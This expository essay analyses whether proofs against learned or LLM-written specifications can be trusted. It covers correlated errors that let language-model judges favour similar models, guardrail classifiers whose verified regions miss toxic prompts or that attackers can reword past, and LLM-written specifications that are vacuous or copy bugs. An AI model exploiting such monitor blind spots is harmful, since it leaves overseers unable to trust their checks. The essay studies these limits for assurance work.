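Language models often agree on wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

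A judge that decides by working out its own answer accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. Suppose a system answers 20% of questions wrongly, the judge is also wrong on half of those, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the shared errors. The judge then falsely accepts 20% × 50% × 60% = 6% of all answers. If the judge were instead wrong on 10% of questions regardless of the system's errors, and their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would falsely accept 0.7%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

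Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same kind of favouritism towards models similar to the judge, whoever made them. They measured similarity by how much more often two models agree than their accuracies would produce by chance. In one example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy.

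Better models don't seem to solve this. Both papers found that more accurate models make more similar errors, and Goel and colleagues found this when comparing only models from different developers. Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models more than a year old, but a newer test suggests that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among people.

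Taking a majority vote of several models therefore helps less than one might hope. On the questions about Colombian law, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting doesn't reveal which one. A stop-sign rule can avoid the vote by requiring *f* to brake when any of several detectors outputs yes.

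### Different training data for *g*

Xie and colleagues sensibly advise training *g* on different data from *f*, and preferably with a different architecture. If both networks learn from photographs in which faded signs are labelled "no sign", both will miss faded signs, and the proof will still succeed.

But evidence from language models suggests it isn't enough. In the larger comparison by Kim and colleagues, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, three times as often as chance. Goel and colleagues also report that switching to a quite different architecture may not make errors more diverse. Models from different companies probably learn from much of the same text, so two detectors trained on entirely separate photographs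 could share fewer errors. Nobody has measured how often specification networks share errors.

Separate photographs also don't help if some signs are hard for every network. Knight and Leveson suggested, as one explanation for their results, that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. If both datasets contain few signs in snow, taking the photographs in different cities doesn't help. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers work out how components could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than leaving diversity to chance.

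The engineers can do the same with labelled images. Suppose *g* misses 200 of 10,000 signs and *f* misses 100. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to miss the same sign twice. If both miss 20 of the same signs, joint misses are ten times as common as expected, the same excess as in the experiment with the 27 programs. The engineers can then look at those 20 photographs. If 15 show snow, they know to collect more photographs of signs in snow before retraining either network.

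## How far the specification itself can be checked

Photographs of the signs that *g* missed only reveal weaknesses on signs that somebody photographed. The engineers would rather prove something about *g* on every image, as they did for *f*. One can object that this only moves the problem:

1. A proof supports a claim about the requirement only as far as the specification matches the requirement.
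2. A learned specification makes mistakes, so somebody has to validate it.
3. To validate it, engineers can either test it on a sample or prove that it meets a further specification.
4. The further specification needs validation too, so at some point the evidence has to come from a sample.

If this is right, no chain of proofs can replace labelled photographs.

### Where the regress stops

A system can be better than its specification. For example, the car misses only 0.02% of signs if it brakes whenever *f* or *g* would. But the proof alone supports only the claim that the car misses at most 2%, so the first step of the argument holds.

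A learned specification needs no validation when its behavior is itself the requirement, as when a manufacturer wants a small network to behave exactly like the large one it replaces. A stop-sign detector *g* does need validation, because people want the car to brake for actual stop signs, and *g* can misidentify them.

People can validate a specification by reading it, as well as by sampling or by another proof. "The car keeps at least two metres from any object" covers infinitely many situations, and a reader can judge the sentence without sampling any of them. Readers make mistakes, and somebody has to check a sample of their judgements to find out how often. But a reader can notice a missing case that no test included.

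The further specification can also be partial. For instance, engineers can prove that *g* gives the same answer when an image becomes slightly darker. This formula is easy to write and needs no second detector, but it rules out only one kind of error. A *g* that never outputs yes also satisfies it.

Checking one detector against another gains nothing by itself. Suppose the engineers prove that *g* outputs yes whenever a third network *h* does. Then *f* misses only signs that *g* misses, and *g* misses only signs that *h* misses, so the miss rate of *h* is at least as high as that of *g*. If *g* misses 2% of signs and *h* misses 3%, the two proofs limit the miss rate of *f* to 3%, but measuring *g* directly would have limited it to 2%. The extra proof helps only if somebody has measured *h* much more thoroughly than *g*. With 300 labelled signs and no miss, the engineers can limit the miss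 rate of *g* to 1%. If a certification body has tested *h* on three million signs from the same roads without a miss, the extra proof lowers this limit to one in a million.

A chain of proofs therefore has to end in something that people have either read or sampled. Some specifications combine the two. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that choose the bit rate of a video stream. It is hard to write down which choices are wrong, but engineers have used simpler, hand-written algorithms for the same job for years. Chaudhary and colleagues grouped recorded decisions of these algorithms into rules. Each rule gives an interval for every input, such as the amount of video in the buffer. When all the inputs fall within their intervals, the network must choose one of the bit rates that the older algorithms chose in that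 range.

An engineer can read such a rule and see whether it makes sense, but its intervals also contain inputs for which nobody recorded a decision. Chaudhary and colleagues describe their rules as guidance rather than strict requirements, because a network should be allowed to outperform the algorithms it replaces.

### Proving something about the judge

A guardrail classifier reads a prompt and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The chatbot refuses prompts that score above a threshold. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that such classifiers recognise every harmful prompt of a certain kind. They trained three classifiers, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

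Nobody has a formula for "harmful prompt", so they looked for a definition inside the classifier. Its last hidden layer turns each prompt into a list of numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and the final step computes

> score = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The function σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a larger sum always gives a higher score. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts known to be toxic through the network and drew a box around the resulting points. This box is the harmful region, and the claim to prove is that every point in it scores above the threshold.

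We can prove the claim without a solver. The score is lowest where the sum is smallest, and each number contributes to the sum separately, so we take the lower end of a number's range if its weight is positive and the upper end if its weight is negative. Computing the score at that one corner is enough to prove or disprove the claim for the whole box.

For example, let the weights be 2 and −1, with *b* = 0, and let the box run from 1 to 3 for *x*₁ and from 0 to 4 for *x*₂. The smallest sum is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, at the corner (1, 4). Its score is 0.12, so with a threshold of 0.5 this corner is a counterexample. But suppose all the known toxic prompts lie on the diagonal from (1, 0) to (3, 4). Each has a sum of 2 and a score of 0.88, so the classifier gets them all right, and the counterexample is in a part of the box that contains no known prompts. To reduce this problem, Kezins and colleagues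 rotate the box to fit the points. In this example, the rotated box shrinks to the diagonal and no longer contains the counterexample.

Rotation helps less when there are thousands of dimensions. The last hidden layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. If each number randomly raised or lowered the sum by 1, the sum for a typical prompt would be within about 64 of the average, while the worst corner would be 4,096 below it.

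Kezins and colleagues found counterexamples for all three classifiers, with one box or several smaller ones, and at both thresholds they tried. Empty corners don't fully explain this, because some of the toxic prompts used to draw the regions scored 0.07 or less, below every threshold in the study. Since the single box contains all 10,000 points, one such prompt is enough to disprove the claim. Running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts finds these failures without the box and also shows their text.

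They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated the share of each distribution that scores above the threshold. The table compares this coverage with an ordinary test on 100 toxic prompts. The lower threshold is the lowest score among these prompts.

| Classifier | Toxic test prompts detected | Coverage | Coverage at the lower threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
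| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% (same threshold) |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |

These percentages are exact for the fitted distribution, but the distribution probably fits badly. BERT detected 86 of the 100 test prompts, but its coverage is only 55%. At the lower threshold its coverage is 100%, although some of the known toxic prompts score below that threshold. Counting the detected prompts is enough to find what share of the 10,000 prompts a classifier detects.

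The harmful region is itself a learned specification because its edges come from examples, and kinds of harm missing from those examples have no region. To test the regions, Kezins and colleagues drew them around 9,900 toxic prompts and checked how many of 100 other toxic prompts fell inside. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single box contained only 23% of the new prompts and several smaller boxes contained at most 28%, so even a successful proof would have left out almost three quarters of them. The box for GPT-2 contained 83%, but it also contained many harmless prompts, for which a low score is correct.

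A counterexample to this claim is a list of numbers that nobody can turn back into a prompt, whereas a counterexample to the stop-sign rule is an image. We therefore can't tell whether the error is in the classifier or the region, or whether any prompt produces those numbers. The proof also covers only the final step of the classifier, so it does not apply if an attacker rewords a toxic prompt and the earlier layers place it outside the region.

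This attempt fits the regress argument well because the proof takes one line of arithmetic, and everything that connects it to harmful prompts comes from a sample.

### Readable specifications that language models write

For ordinary programs, engineers can often write a specification that contains no neural network, again as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. Language models now write many of these specifications, but each one still has a fixed meaning and a person can read it.

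Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, give the example of a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a specification with two parts:

- The input lies between "A" and "z" in the character table.
- If the input is a lower-case letter, the output is an upper-case letter.

The verifier proved that the method satisfies this specification. But the specification also allows "a" to become "Q", puts no limit on what happens to capital letters, and excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. A reader who knows what the method should do can find all three problems in a minute.

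Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications written by six language models and two older tools, all of which a verifier had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they placed no limit on the output. In another 5.6%, the code no longer matched the original program, usually because the model had changed it.

The test of specification quality used five correct runs of each method and up to five altered outputs for each run. A good specification accepts the correct output and rejects the altered ones. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest verification rate, at 94% of the methods in one benchmark. But in nine out of ten of its verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid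 input, so the guarantee was vacuous.

These scores are also sampled evidence, and they agreed with two human raters on 67 of 100 specifications. When Misu and colleagues gave the scores to the coding agent Codex as feedback, the share of one benchmark's methods that had a good, verified specification rose from 60% to 75%, measured on tests the agent had not seen. Claude Code, another coding agent, improved from 52% to 62%, but fewer of its specifications passed the verifier.

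The correct outputs in this evaluation come from running a reference program. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score to train a model, rewarding it for specifications that rule out outputs the program can't produce. A high score means that the specification closely describes what the program does, so a specification with a perfect score also describes any bugs in the program.

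Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested the specifications that language models write when the program may be incorrect. They gave three models 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs from programming contests, each with a description of its task. The models wrote a specification for each program without being told whether the program was correct. If the specification matches the task, an incorrect program should fail verification.

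About a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that matched the task, according to an automatic classification based on up to 40 test cases per program. Most of the others failed verification for different reasons, such as syntax errors. Some wrong programs passed:

| Model | Correct programs verified | Wrong programs verified | Chance that a verified program is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
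| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 61% |

The last column assumes that half of all programs are correct before anyone checks them. With GPT-5.4-mini, a successful proof raises the chance that the program is correct only from 50% to 61%. For all three models, more than half of the specifications that let a wrong program pass described its faulty behaviour as if it were intended. The rest were too weak to expose the bug. Wang and colleagues call the first kind "misled". Misled specifications resemble the problem of two networks that share errors, except that here the model can copy the error directly from the program.

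One remedy is to hide the program from the model. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave language models only the description of a programming problem and asked for a specification in Verus, a verification system for the language Rust. They tested the specifications on hidden examples, including "hacks", inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's programs. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the 581 problems, though stronger models have appeared since. Two other closed models reached 51% and 58%, and three open ones reached 22% to 26%.

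Weak specifications were again a large part of the problem. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed all the tests with valid inputs and correct outputs on 77% of problems, but only 58% once the tests also included invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Writing the specification can be harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model had solved, in Python, 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

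A language model can also check specifications, but the check then depends on a learned model again. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it accepted 49 of 191 that Agarwal and colleagues had shown to be wrong.

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) suspect that such a judge goes wrong partly because it sees the requirement and then expects the specification to match. They have one model read only the specification and describe it in plain English, and another compare this description with the requirement. In one example, the program was supposed to remove the first element of a list, but the specification described removing the last, and the English description made the difference obvious.

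They tested this on 362 specifications in the language Dafny, 182 of which did not match their requirement. All 182 programs still passed the verifier. Earlier researchers had planted the mismatches so that the programs would pass, so the result doesn't show how often such errors occur naturally. The two-step method detected 94.5% of the mismatches. Averaged over matching and mismatching specifications, its accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 88.9% for a single model that saw both texts and received the same hints. With the strongest judge they tried, a variant in which the second model also saw the specification had almost no advantage over that single model.

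The English description is also useful because the person who wanted the program can read it. Reading the 5,000 or so weights of even a tiny detector network wouldn't show them that it misses signs in snow.

An engineer can also use a solver to check a readable specification. For the method that swaps the case of letters, the solver can search for an input for which the specification accepts two different outputs. If it returns "a" with the outputs "B" and "C", the engineer sees immediately that the specification is too weak. This check needs no labels or sample. The engineer can then repair the specification by adding one line, whereas repairing a detector means retraining it and measuring its errors again.

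Readers overlook things, and long specifications are hard to read. Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark whose makers read their own specifications and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth translated the task poorly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends using language models to propose specifications, but not trusting them to validate the result. Engineers should check that a proposed specification can be satisfied, can be traced to a requirement, and agrees with how the system behaves.

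In the stop-sign rule, the part "if *g* outputs yes, brake" can also be checked by reading it. That does not help check *g* itself, so the sampled tests have to concentrate on *g*.

### A program that may be perfect

A proof against a readable specification still leaves some doubt, because the verifier may have a bug or the reader may have missed a mistake. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed how to use this doubt in a calculation. They considered safety systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. For example, a reactor might have a complicated shutdown program *A* and a much simpler one, *B*. The shutdown fails only if both fail on the same demand.

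We can't multiply the failure rates of *A* and *B* to find how often both fail, because the same difficult situation may defeat both programs. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the failure rate of *A* by the probability that *B* is imperfect, meaning that it would fail at some point if it operated long enough.

> P(both fail) = P(*B* is imperfect) × P(both fail, given that *B* is imperfect)
>
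> ≤ P(*B* is imperfect) × P(*A* fails)

The first line holds because a perfect *B* never fails. The second rests on the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect *B* fails whenever *A* does. The multiplication is valid because *B* is either perfect or imperfect before any demand arrives, and a difficult demand can't change which it is, even though it can make both programs more likely to fail.

Suppose *A* fails on one demand in 1,000, and an assessor is 99% confident that *B* is perfect. The probability that both fail is then at most one in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 demands without a failure. The 99% is a degree of belief about *B*, and a proof is a good reason to set it high if *B* is simple and people can read its specification.

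The assessor may also worry about a mistake that affects both programs, such as a misunderstanding of how the reactor behaves. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability *C* that both channels are useless:

> P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × P(*B* is imperfect) × P(*A* fails)

If *C* is one in 10,000, the limit rises from 1 to about 11 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from *C*.

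Suppose the car brakes whenever *f* or *g* would, and we treat *g* as channel *B*. Since *g* misses 2% of signs, its probability of imperfection is 1, so the formula gives only the failure rate of *f*. Using 2% instead would multiply the two failure rates, which is valid only if *f* and *g* err independently.

A network with a proof against *g* doesn't qualify as possibly perfect either, since a copy of *g* has the same proof.

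Even a test in which the detector made no errors would be weak evidence that it is perfect. Suppose engineers initially give *g* a one in a million chance of being perfect, and otherwise expect it to miss one sign in ten million. An imperfect *g* would have a 74% chance of passing a test on three million signs. If *g* passes, the chance that it is perfect rises only from 1 to 1.35 in a million. A low initial chance seems reasonable, since Mangal and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a trained network is correct on its entire input space.

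The calculation does work for the narrower claim that *f* never breaks the stop-sign rule. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a bug in the verifier or a mistyped query has produced a false proof. If tests of *f* against *g* show violations on at most 0.03% of signs, the probability of a violation is roughly 1% of 0.03%, or 0.0003%. Adding the 2% of signs that *g* misses gives an upper limit of 2.0003% for missed signs.

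To build a channel that could be perfect, engineers need a task that people can define. A short program that brakes whenever the radar measures an object within the stopping distance might qualify, if we ignore radar errors. It would help prevent collisions, but it would not make the car stop for a stop sign at an empty junction.
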